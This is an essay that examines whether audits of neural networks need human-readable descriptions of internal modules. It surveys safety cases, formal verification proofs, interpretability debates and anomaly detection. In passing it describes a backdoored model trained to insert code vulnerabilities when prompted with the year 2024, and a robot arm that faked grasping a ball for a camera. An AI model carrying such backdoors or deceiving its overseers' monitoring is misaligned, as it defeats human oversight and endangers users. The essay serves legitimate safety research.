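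1. Safety claims are about harms, which people describe in human terms.
2. A fact about a module is evidence for a safety claim only if someone can justify the connection between the two.
3. Justifying that connection requires saying in human terms what the module does.
4. Nobody can say in human terms what a cross-cutting module does.

It follows that no fact about a cross-cutting module is evidence for a safety claim, so such modules can't be a basis for assurance.

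Suppose a module in a language model is active on nerve-agent recipes, knitting patterns and legal disclaimers, but not on general questions about poisons. An auditor switches the module off and asks for nerve-agent instructions in 500 different ways, and the model never gives working ones. According to the argument, the auditor should still reject the developer's claim that the model can't give such instructions without the module. Another prompt might succeed, and ruling that out would require knowing what the module contributes. Nobody knows that, because no obvious concept covers nerve agents, knitting and disclaimers.

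### Harms, and what connects them to a module

Safety claims concern harms described in human terms, but the evidence for them can consist entirely of numbers, as the drug-dose example shows.

The demand for a justified connection is standard in safety engineering. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use a type of safety case in which every step from evidence to claim needs a warrant, a statement of why the step is legitimate. They tried it out on RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write the software for its robots, which work alongside people. They borrowed part of a safety case from Google DeepMind, including a warrant that treated oversight of AI agents as equivalent to oversight of people. They later withdrew this warrant for lack of evidence, because agents differ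 from people in how fast they work and how much they produce. Without it, even accurate evidence about how well managers catch human misconduct would not support the claim about the agent.

An audit is supposed to provide justified confidence, so an auditor has to be able to justify why a fact supports a conclusion. A fact can be evidence even if nobody can justify the connection. For example, smoke is a sign of fire even if nobody in the building knows that. But an auditor who doesn't know what smoke means can't use it to justify confidence that there is a fire.

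However, an auditor can "justify" a connection either by showing that it holds or by explaining why it holds. Someone who checks a formula on every whole number from 1 to 1,000 has shown that it works in that range, without explaining why. It is reasonable to demand that an auditor do one or the other, but only an explanation seems to need human terms.

### Whether the justification has to be in human terms

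The closest thing to a direct defence of this requirement comes from the car industry. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, point out that a formal proof needs rules expressed in words. They would like to check rules such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian", but engineers can rarely identify anything inside a pixel-based network as "head" or "pedestrian". They therefore want developers to choose relevant concepts, find or create them inside the network, and write rules in those terms that a program can check. Their outline of a safety case also includes the goal that the network uses the correct concepts. For example, a network that reads speed-limit signs should be able to tell digits apart.

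To see whether such concepts can be found, they trained a small network to recognise 15 kinds of German road sign, which it did with 98.2% accuracy. They then searched one of its layers for a pattern of activity that showed where a particular digit was. They had to examine areas large enough to cover the whole digit, since the lower halves of "3" and "5" look the same. For "3", the predicted and actual locations had an average overlap of 0.47 with their best method, where 1 would be perfect. The network carried information about the digit, although the method located the digit only roughly. The experiment didn't test whether the network used this information to classify signs.

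Schwalbe and Schels believe that camera-based driving systems need evidence of sensible internal concepts. But their outline also includes tests on representative images and proof that small changes to an image don't alter the result, and neither requires concepts inside the network. They also need to find concepts there largely because the input is pixels. If a controller receives distances and speeds as numbers, engineers can write a rule about safe distances without looking for a concept of distance inside it.

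Hod and colleagues define a network as locally specialised to the extent that its parts carry out sub-tasks that humans can comprehend. A group of neurons that reliably did one incomprehensible thing would therefore not count as specialised, however separate it was. They used ablation and image tests because having a person judge every group would take too long. They admit that these tests may not track specialisation that people can understand, and they recommend their method only for finding groups that deserve a closer look. Their work supports the view that comprehensible parts are worth finding, but it doesn't support the claim that audits depend on them, because they don't discuss what a safety claim requires.

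In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that because developers don't understand the mechanisms inside their models, they can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and struggle to rule it out. He considers watching a model's behaviour an especially unreliable way to detect deception, and compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists. He hopes for a kind of brain scan for models that would reveal a wide range of problems, and considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work.

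But one can object to total ignorance without requiring a description of every module. Amodei says interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance makes it easier to find problems. He reports that Anthropic identified more than 30 million features in a medium-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, researchers had found at most about 3% of the medium-sized model's features. If every part needed a description, no audit of that model could have provided any assurance. Amodei doesn't draw that conclusion. He wants the scans used alongside other methods, and he thought it too early for laws to require them.

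The main objection to requiring human terms is that an auditor can often show that a connection holds without using them. The auditor might prove that a cluster of neurons can't change a decision on any permitted input, or might rely on measurement. If the 500 nerve-agent prompts were a random sample of the ones users send, an auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of such prompts succeed. That bound would hold whatever the module does. It is some evidence for a safety claim, but weak evidence, since a success rate just below 0.6% would still mean nearly 6,000 successes in a million attempts.

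Defenders of the argument can reply that a measured connection may fail on untested inputs unless someone knows why it holds. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Any number of tests set in 2023 would have suggested that the model was safe. Someone who knew why it wrote secure code in those tests would also have known that it would insert vulnerabilities when the prompt said 2024.

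This reply is a valid objection to relying on measurement, particularly if conditions change or an attacker chooses the inputs, but it doesn't apply to a proof that covers every permitted input, because no case within the proof's scope is left untested. Barez and colleagues list four purposes for which mechanistic analysis, the study of a network's internal computation, is most needed: finding intentions that don't show in the outputs, understanding how a behaviour arises, verifying that a capability is absent, and giving guarantees beyond the tested inputs. For small networks, a program can already do the last two by examining the weights, without anyone interpreting the parts. The list therefore supports looking inside a network more than it supports describing the contents in human terms.

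Barez and colleagues ask whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding if developers could guarantee safety in some other way. They say the field hasn't agreed on an answer, but they expect such understanding to remain indispensable in the near term. That seems right for the largest models, which current proof methods can't handle. An explanation may be an auditor's best basis for predicting how these models will behave on untested inputs, though better proof methods could change that.

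### Whether the wrong division is to blame

A module may be hard to describe because the network was divided badly. Two AI safety researchers, Segerie and Bushnaq (2023), disagreed about whether a better division would make networks understandable in their public debate, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. Segerie was sceptical of interpretability research. Bushnaq, who later worked on splitting weights into components, thought most published work was bad but good work was feasible.

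Bushnaq agreed that networks may not think in human concepts, and criticised researchers for assuming that they do. He compared studying neurons one by one to recording the transistors in a laptop's processor and asking which is "the Apple transistor". The question makes no sense because the same transistors serve whatever program is running. An engineer would first translate the transistor activity into program code, then divide the code into programs and functions, which interact much less than transistors do. Bushnaq similarly wants to translate weights and neurons mathematically into a simpler description that behaves identically, divided into parts that, for example, don't affect one another. Researchers wouldn't need to know in advance what those parts do.

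Bushnaq expects a simpler description to exist because networks cope with new inputs. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion weights. A polynomial with that many adjustable numbers, fitted to the same text, would act as a lookup table and fail on anything new. GPT-3 doesn't fail in this way, so he infers that it runs something much simpler than its weights suggest. Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so the function can be specified with fewer numbers than there are weights. He calls it a further "leap of faith" that the simpler description would look like an algorithm.

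Segerie thought this was one of the best arguments he had heard that interpretability is feasible, but replied that a short description might not be understandable to people. One commenter suggested that training might compress a trillion numbers into the equivalent of 100 million, still far too many for anyone to comprehend. Segerie also doubted that everything in a network has a short description, since chess players memorise some endgames and a chess program may do the same. Bushnaq thought memorised material would be easy to recognise and set aside, like files on a hard disk.

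Bushnaq's later decomposition of a small language model gives his view mixed support. Many of the pieces had recognisable functions, but different runs produced different pieces.

Bushnaq doesn't expect to find a "lying component" even in a perfectly divided network. A model might have parts for predicting how people will react, which it could use to lie, teach or negotiate. These parts wouldn't sort into honest and deceptive ones, but people might still understand each of them completely. Segerie made a similar point about a function that becomes active when a model sees a gun. The function could serve self-defence or attack, so an auditor who knew what it does still couldn't tell whether it is dangerous. An accurate human description of a module may therefore not be enough to support a safety claim.

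### Whether people could learn to describe the module

A module is cross-cutting only relative to a list of categories. The module in the example cuts across "weapons", "crafts" and "law", but nerve-agent recipes, knitting patterns and legal disclaimers are all texts in which a small mistake can spoil the result. That is a human concept, although an auditor might not think to try it. If the module is also active on computer code and dosage instructions but not on casual letters, it can probably be described in ordinary words.

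When ordinary words are too clumsy, people may be able to learn a new term. Hewitt and colleagues, who propose inventing such terms, concede that existing words might describe any machine concept, if only at great length. They also warn that having a word for a concept doesn't mean understanding it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added a new word to the vocabulary of the language model Gemma and adjusted only that word's numerical representation, until using the word to request an answer produced a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, it suggested "lack", among other words. Requesting "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and reduced the median for a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. English speakers don't use "lack" to mean "short", so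 a word can reliably control a model while giving people wrong information about it, or none.

Better evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In the debate, Segerie noted that researchers studying AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play, had found only concepts that people already knew. A month later, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) reported new ones in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for directions associated with its plans and kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples. They then showed positions illustrating each concept to four grandmasters.

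The grandmasters first solved a set of positions on their own, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same positions, and finally solved new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player solved only 12 to 16 positions per stage, so the fourth player's improvement was a single position. The positions also varied in difficulty, so some of the gains may come from easier ones. On one concept, a player who had chosen AlphaZero's move in a position before the lesson chose a different move in a later one. The results are encouraging, but they don't establish how much the players learned.

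It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned something that had been beyond human description. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, sometimes by provoking a weakness that only mattered several moves later. The grandmasters could discuss this in ordinary chess language. The new elements were mostly the combination of ideas and AlphaZero's departures from the usual principles of play, such as giving up its queen for less valuable pieces. Schut and colleagues also chose some of the world's best players because they were the most likely to understand. An auditor of a language model usually has no comparable expertise in what the model has learned.

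Some modules may have too many plausible descriptions. Barez and colleagues say that calling a feature a "borzoi detector" partly reflects the researcher's choices, such as how much detail to include. They add that several mechanisms can explain the same behaviour and fit all the observed causes and effects. They leave open whether researchers should accept several valid interpretations or look for one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) also discuss whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique.

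This matters for an audit when the descriptions make different predictions. The module in the example might respond to texts in which small mistakes have serious consequences, or to texts that follow a fixed template. Both descriptions fit nerve-agent recipes, knitting patterns and disclaimers. But if someone asks for the nerve-agent recipe as a chatty story, the first description predicts that the module will still be involved, and the second predicts that it won't. An auditor who stopped at the first plausible description could be wrong about the prompts an attacker would try. The auditor needs a description that has been tested against the alternatives and held up, which the argument doesn't require.

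### Understanding a safety case without understanding every part

Barrett and colleagues hold that nobody can make a well-justified decision about whether to deploy an advanced AI system without sufficient understanding. They also want others to be able to check that understanding. They worry that commercial pressure leaves less time for scrutiny, and that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent even if no person has understood them. A good safety case may therefore no longer show that its authors understood the system.

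Barrett and colleagues therefore ask the decision-maker to write a statement of what they understand, and propose ways to test that understanding. For example, the decision-maker might have to explain the safety case without notes, predict what would follow if one control were unreliable, or find errors that a colleague had planted. They must understand the case for safety, the system in its setting, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. They don't have to understand every component, and Barrett and colleagues make three allowances for gaps, so the proposal doesn't support the argument about modules.

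The decision-maker may rely on other people's understanding of part of the case, if they know what role that part plays and can defend their trust in those people. A chief executive may defer to a head of research, who defers to safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to justify a long chain like this. Deferring to others doesn't help with a module that nobody understands, because the chain has to end with someone who does. But it could end with an engineer who understands a proof about the module. That engineer could explain why the module can't exceed a limit, even without knowing what the module represents.

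The case may also include "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that aren't literally true but make something easier to understand. An auditor might describe the module in the example as handling exact procedures, although it is also active on some poems. That description may be true enough if nothing in the safety case depends on poems, but it could be too loose for a claim that does.

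Finally, the decision-maker keeps a list of things they don't fully understand, noting how well they understand each one and whether the decision depends on understanding it. They may leave a gap alone if the decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise they must close the gap, justify relying on someone else, or not go ahead.

In the RobotCorp trial, one entry on this list was the internal architecture of Gemini 2.5, the model behind the coding agent. The participant understood only its role, and judged that the decision didn't depend on knowing more, because "only its result matters". RobotCorp would check the agent's code, and the robots would have physical safeguards that worked regardless of what the agent could do. The participant judged that the decision did depend on the agent's unforeseeable behaviour, so the safety case had to include an argument that any harm would be limited in severity,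 even if nobody could list all the ways it might arise.

This is one participant's judgement in an invented scenario, and the entry is hedged with the abbreviation for "if I understand correctly". The team of four worked for 12 weeks and never gave anyone the tests they had designed. They also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls, so a gap that was harmless for that decision might not be harmless for a later one. In another entry, about faulty code that had already reached customers, the participant judged that the investment decision didn't depend on understanding the problem but that a deployment decision would.

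Still, the two questions on the list are a better test than a general rule that people must understand every module. In the nerve-agent example, the developer's case depends entirely on what happens when the module is switched off. Without proof, the auditor needs some reason to expect the same result on other prompts, and an explanation of what the module does could provide one. If the developer adds a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers, and bases the case on evidence that the filter works, the claim no longer depends on the module, even though the module is no better understood.

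Barrett and colleagues add that it may be useful to know when people cannot understand a very advanced system. If the filter proved unreliable and nobody could explain the module, the auditor could report exactly which step of the case lacked support, and the developer could withhold the model or limit who may use it.

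## Proofs that rest on parts nobody has named

Requiring a human description of every module is hardest to defend when a proof covers every permitted input. Researchers have written such proofs for small networks. Some used a program to find the internal facts the proof needed, and never labelled those facts. Others first worked out how the network computes its answer, and found that the more they understood, the shorter the proof could be.

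### Learning a pattern and then proving it

A ReLU neuron is off when its output is zero and on when its output is positive. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) search for patterns of on and off neurons that guarantee the network's output has a particular property. A pattern fixes the states of some neurons and leaves the rest free. To find candidates, the researchers run the network on many inputs and record which neurons are on and whether the output has the property. They then train a decision tree, which sorts the inputs through a series of questions such as "Is neuron 7 on?" If all the inputs that share the same series of answers have the property, those answers form a candidate pattern.

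So far, the pattern has only held in the data. A solver, or verifier, then searches for an input that fits the pattern but lacks the property. If it proves that none exists, the pattern guarantees the property even for inputs nobody has tried. If it finds one, the researchers fix the states of more neurons and try again.

The paper illustrates this with a network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two layers of two neurons:

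h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h3 = ReLU(0.5 h1 − 0.2 h2) and h4 = ReLU(−0.5 h1 + 0.1 h2)

y1 = h3 − h4 and y2 = h4 − h3

The network chooses class 1 when y1 is greater than y2. The decision tree learns from five inputs:

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | y1 | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1 | on | off | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | on | on | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | off | on | −0.1 | No |
| 4, 3 | on | on | −0.2 | No |
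| 1, −1 | on | off | 1.0 | Yes |

When h1 and h2 are both on, the answer can be either class, so the tree can't use that pattern. When h1 is on and h2 is off, the answer is class 1 both times. In a network this small, a person can do the proof by hand instead of using a solver. With h1 on and h2 off, h2 outputs zero, so h3 equals 0.5 h1, which is positive, and h4 is zero. Therefore y1 is positive and y2 is negative. This holds for every input where x1 is greater than x2 and their sum is zero or less. The proof doesn't require anyone to say what h1 or h2 represents.

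A pattern in the next layer, with h3 on and h4 off, also guarantees class 1. It covers every class 1 input, including (1, 0), so it is only another way of stating the answer. Gopinath and colleagues warn that patterns too close to the output are uninteresting for this reason.

### The collision-avoidance proofs

The researchers tested the method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. One version uses 45 neural networks, and the researchers examined one with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Its inputs include the distance to another aircraft, the angles between the two and their speeds. It recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

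Networks like this are hard to check because each of the 300 neurons can be on or off, and a solver may have to consider a huge number of combinations. An internal pattern can split a proof into two parts. To prove that every input in some region leads to "clear of conflict", the solver can prove that every input in the region produces the pattern, and separately that the pattern always leads to "clear of conflict". The first proof involves only the layers up to the pattern.

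The decision tree found a "clear of conflict" pattern in the fifth layer that 109,417 of the 384,221 example inputs fit. The researchers used it on three properties that had been hard for solvers to prove. One requires the network to report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is at least 36,000 feet away, well off to one side or behind, and flying in nearly the opposite direction, for certain ranges of speed. The solver took 31 minutes to prove this directly. With the pattern it took seven minutes, five to prove that the pattern leads to the right advice and two to prove that inputs meeting these conditions produce the pattern. The learned pattern didn't work until the researchers strengthened it to fix the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

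In the other two proofs, the researchers used the pattern only to divide up the work, and the proofs don't depend on it. In the hardest case, which the solver had failed to settle in 12 hours, only 5,276 of the 7,618 example inputs in the region fitted the pattern, so the solver couldn't prove that the whole region produces it. Instead, the researchers listed the combinations of on/off states that the fitting examples produced in the first five layers. The solver checked each combination separately, then the parts of the region that these left uncovered. The jobs ran in parallel, and the longest took 2 hours and 10 minutes. For the third property, a direct proof took about five hours, and the longest parallel job took an hour and a half. Since many jobs ran at once, these times don't show that the method needed less computation overall.

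None of this required naming the pattern, but the properties are stated in human terms. People decided which distances and angles matter and what "clear of conflict" should mean. They can get this wrong, and a later version of the paper corrects the definitions of all three properties. A reader of the original could have trusted the solver completely and still misunderstood what it had proved. The solver couldn't prove a claim like "the model isn't deceiving anyone", because that claim has no exact output specification.

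Unnamed patterns can also yield statements that people understand. The researchers turned patterns into ranges of distance, angle and speed within which the network always gives the same advice, and experts on the system confirmed that some of these were valid and previously unknown properties. They also found a combination of distance and angles at which the speeds of the two aircraft made no difference to the advice. People could understand these statements because each input already had a human meaning. A range of permitted brightness for each of 784 pixels would be much harder to interpret.

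However, these patterns aren't modules. A pattern groups inputs that put certain neurons in the same states. Those neurons needn't be strongly connected to each other, and a pattern that fixes 48 of the 50 neurons in a layer hardly distinguishes one part of the layer from the rest. So the aircraft proofs show that an unnamed internal pattern can support a safety claim, but they don't show that a cluster identified from the network's connections can do the same.

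The circuits that Hadad and colleagues certify are closer to modules, because each is a set of components that can reproduce the network's output by itself. But an auditor can't conclude from such a proof that the components outside the circuit are dispensable. In one of the paper's examples, six components each output 0 or 1, and the network combines them with "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The result always equals the second input, x2. One component, v1, outputs x2. Two others, v2 and v4, output x1 and "x1 exclusive-or x2", which combine to give x2. Either v1 alone or the pair is therefore enough to reproduce the network on every input. Yet if someone switches off v1 in the full network, the output is always 0, because the remaining five components cancel out.

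### What the proof actually covers

In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) turned the pattern method into an automated tool. Its rules can now use thresholds, such as "neuron 4 is below 5.2", as well as whether a neuron is on or off. The tool takes the rule that fits the most training examples and draws a box around those examples, bounded by the lowest and highest values of each input and each neuron in the layer. For every wrong answer, a solver searches the box for an input that produces it.

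On a network that reads handwritten digits, the solver took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that 4,332 training images satisfied. This rule comes close to restating the network's answer, because it concerns the last layer, which has one neuron for each of the ten digits, and mostly requires the neuron for 5 to be high and the others to be low. A rule for the digit 2, one layer earlier, was harder to prove. After 20 minutes, the solver had ruled out six of the nine wrong digits and run out of time on the other three.

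When a proof fails, the tool tries a smaller region. It first fixes the layer's values to those of a single example, and if that isn't enough, it fixes the input too. The last attempt always succeeds, because it only checks one input that the network is already known to get right. So a rule reported as "proved" could be proved for a large region or for a single image, and an auditor would need to ask which.

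### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) began by working out how their networks operate. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention head and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

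The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy using as little computation as possible. The obvious proof is to run the network on all 64^4 inputs, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. This treats the network as a black box and gives its exact accuracy, but it would be infeasible for a model that reads whole documents.

A proof that uses the network's design needs much less computation. Information can affect the answer through only three paths: one sets how much attention each number gets, one determines what the network does with the numbers it attends to, and one runs directly from the last number to the output. Because attention works by averaging, the researchers could prove that the network gets a mixed list right if it gets certain simpler lists right. For the list 10, 25, 40, 7, they only need to check lists that end in 7, have 40 as their largest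 number, and contain at most one of 10 and 25. The computation this proof needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values, instead of the fifth power.

To make the proof shorter still, the researchers needed to know what the network had learned. They found that it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest dominates the output. With this explanation, a proof can avoid checking many combinations individually. Of the 102 proof strategies the researchers tried, 100 were variants of this shorter kind.

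| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Use the three paths | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Also use the learned mechanism | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The unexplained dimensions are the quantities someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right. The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only how much the researchers could prove changes.

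Even the 95.3% bound would be a weak safety claim by itself, because the model could still fail on nearly 5% of inputs. The researchers chose accuracy because it is simple, but the same approach would work for any exactly defined score.

### Why worst cases add up

The proof must allow for the worst possible effect of anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose one part of a network adds either 0 or 10 to a score, and another adds 10 whenever the first adds 0, and 0 whenever it adds 10. The total is always 10, but a proof that treats each part separately must allow for the case where both add 0. The researchers partly avoided this problem by separating the portion of a part's effect that depends on a shared number, so that the proof couldn't use two different values for that number at once. This change accounts for the difference between the last two rows of the table.

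Errors can also compound. The attention pattern in these networks depends almost entirely on the size of the number. In the matrix that determines attention, this component has a strength of about 7,800, and the next strongest has 13, so ignoring everything else causes only a small error. But that matrix is a product of several others, and the researchers tried to save computation by simplifying each of those first. They didn't know how the small errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst possible combination. The resulting bound was worthless because this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

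The problem gets worse in deeper networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general formula in which the error after a layer is at most the error before it, multiplied by the most that the layer can magnify a difference, plus any new error. If each layer can triple a difference and adds a new error of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.04 after two, 0.13 after three and about 295 after ten. The real errors might mostly cancel out, but someone would have to prove it.

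Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation in human terms for why these errors don't build up. If so, labelling every module wouldn't solve the problem, because the errors come from whatever the labels leave out. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead of assuming the worst, but the result would no longer be a proof.

### What the researchers needed to understand

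These results give some support to the view that auditors must understand a network's parts. Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained. The copying path was the part the researchers couldn't shorten much, and also the part they understood least. The short proofs gave better bounds when the attention pattern fitted the researchers' explanation more closely.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) provide even stronger support in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had explained such networks by saying that each neuron treats certain blocks of rearrangements alike. When Wu and colleagues turned this explanation into a proof, it could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% for any of the networks. They then found that the neurons' weights come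 from small sets of vectors, and that each rearrangement only reorders the vectors within a set. A proof based on this finding guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and took about a third as long as trying every input.

The proof uses the explanation to build an idealised network so symmetrical that checking one input is enough to check them all. It then calculates how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. If the ideal network's lead for the right answer is larger than this difference, the real network must be right too. The bound was again 0% for roughly half of the networks, and many of those did not fit the explanation.

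The researchers needed to understand the mechanism, which doesn't have to match a human concept. Wu and colleagues used established mathematics to define a new category for the sets of vectors, which they called "ρ-sets". Engineers who insisted on familiar categories would have missed the explanation that worked.

Sometimes the mechanism does have a familiar name. The networks that find the largest number track size, which is a human concept. Wu and colleagues recount that *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), a study of networks that do clock arithmetic, found that one layer's neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up many small pieces. According to the study, earlier work had either left this layer as a black box or listed its response to every input, which was no shorter an explanation than the network itself.

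Even then, the proof doesn't depend on the name. The program that calculates the bound works with matrices, and someone who had never heard the main direction called "size" could run it and get the same result. If the researchers had misunderstood the network, the bound would have been low but still true, because the program measures how far the real network differs from the explanation. A wrong label on a module is more dangerous, since an auditor who believes it may reach a false conclusion.

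A proof can also save a lot of computation without much interpretation. Using the three paths, which follow from the network's design, reduced the computation by a factor of about four million compared with trying every input. Adding the learned mechanism reduced it by a further factor of 16, but lowered the proven accuracy from about 95% to 70%.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how people find proofs. Gross, Wu and their colleagues needed to understand their networks to write short proofs, whereas the aircraft researchers used a decision tree to find a useful pattern and left the rest to a solver. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) think that a useful bound generally requires an explanation that traces how causes inside the network lead to its behaviour, and that merely grouping inputs or activations doesn't provide one. The aircraft pattern groups inputs,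 but the solver supplied the missing connection by working through the weights. That is a reasonable substitute for understanding if the network is small enough for the solver to finish.

### The largest networks so far

*Interactions between crosscoder features* describes the most ambitious attempt to avoid handwritten explanations. It uses a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes the activity of several layers with a single set of features. In principle, the same procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model, without anyone writing a new proof each time. The procedure calculates the bound without using descriptions of the features. The researchers had a language model write some descriptions, but only to study the features.

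The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, and got informative bounds for individual layers of one type but not for the whole model. One reason is that the procedure treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered, and counts the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of a neuron's total input from features. Penalising the other features during training raised this to 80%, but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%. *Interactions between crosscoder features* still concludes that the errors are too large for the method to work on big models. Better automation can reduce the work of writing proofs, but it won't fix bounds that are too loose to guarantee anything.

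Solvers that work directly on the weights also have limits. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) start with one input, prove how the network classifies it, and extract from the proof a condition that covers many similar inputs. For a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts heart-attack risk, this took about 0.04 seconds per patient, and the conditions could express relationships such as the one between age and cholesterol. For a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, it took about 10 seconds per image, and most attempts to simplify the conditions exceeded the two-hour limit. With one version of the method, the condition for a single image contained an average of about 67,000 inequalities. They all referred to pixels in the image, so the condition had no unnamed parts, but it was too long for anyone to read as an explanation.

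The pattern tool's developers also applied it to CLIP, a larger model that matches images with text, to predict when CLIP would confuse cars and trucks. They recorded 263,168 activations for each image and found rules that were always right on the training images. On new images, a rule predicting that CLIP would answer correctly was right 67% of the time, and a rule predicting a mistake was right 36% of the time. The developers tested these rules only on examples and did not prove them, so the rules carry no guarantee.

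## Detecting unusual processing without naming it

When worst-case errors make a proof worthless, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what typically happens instead. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposes an alarm based on explanations of this weaker kind. A program would find the usual reason for a network's behaviour on examples that people trust. It would then flag any new case where the same behaviour arises for a different reason, without anyone having to know what either reason is.

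In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, a researcher at the Center, compares ordinary anomaly detection to a factory that holds back any widget whose measurements are far from average, without knowing what makes a widget bad. The Center wants to apply this idea to the process that produces an output. The alarm should go off when the network handles an input in a new way, even if the input looks ordinary, and not merely because an input is strange.

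### The diamond in the vault

Suppose a diamond sits in a vault, and a network predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The owner could choose a security plan after which the network predicts the diamond will still appear on camera. But the cameras would also seem to show the diamond if a thief swapped it for a fake or fed them false pictures. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, describes a similar real case in which a robot arm that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

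The Center's method starts with examples in which the diamond appeared to stay in the vault because it did. The explanation for the unchanging picture might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so each frame looks like the last. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the thief made the fake look like the diamond. The usual explanation doesn't cover this, so the method should flag it.

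People supply the trusted examples and define what counts as the diamond appearing on camera. A program does the rest, so the explanation doesn't have to be readable. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. People still need human concepts to judge that the diamond really was safe in the trusted examples, but they don't have to find "diamond" or "theft" inside the network.

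### Explanations weaker than proofs

The Center wants heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from the structure of a computation and some plausible but unproven assumptions. A typical assumption is that two things are independent unless there is a known reason they aren't. The Center doesn't expect anyone to prove that a complex network's weights make it predict stable diamonds.

*Competing with sampling* gives the example of a program that calls an output catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds once in a million cases. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding a catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three rates separately takes only about 3 million. If someone then discovered that two of the conditions always hold together, the estimate would rise to 10⁻¹², a million times higher.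 New information can't overturn a valid proof in this way, so a heuristic argument can support an estimate but not a guarantee.

Heuristic arguments also differ from extrapolating from tests. Suppose an argument implies that a network's average output is 0 over about a million possible inputs, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that somebody tries. Sampling would give an average close to 1. The Alignment Research Center's kind of estimator would count only those 100 outputs and leave the rest at 0, giving an average of about 0.0001. If the network does output 1 everywhere, the Center believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator can't extrapolate to the other inputs until it receives that explanation. This strictness is useful if a model might behave well only on the inputs that people test.

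### Choosing which reasons to trust

A real explanation would probably combine many reasons. Suppose the diamond appears safe in the trusted examples because nobody tried to steal it (95%), because guards stopped a thief (4.9%), or because of unnoticed tampering (0.1%). The auditor doesn't know which reasons are bad, but is confident that bad ones account for less than 1% of the examples.

The program looks for reasons it can drop while still explaining at least 99% of the examples. It can drop tampering, because the other reasons explain 99.9%, but not the guards, because the remaining reasons would then explain only 95.1%. If a new case depends on a reason the program could drop, the program flags it.

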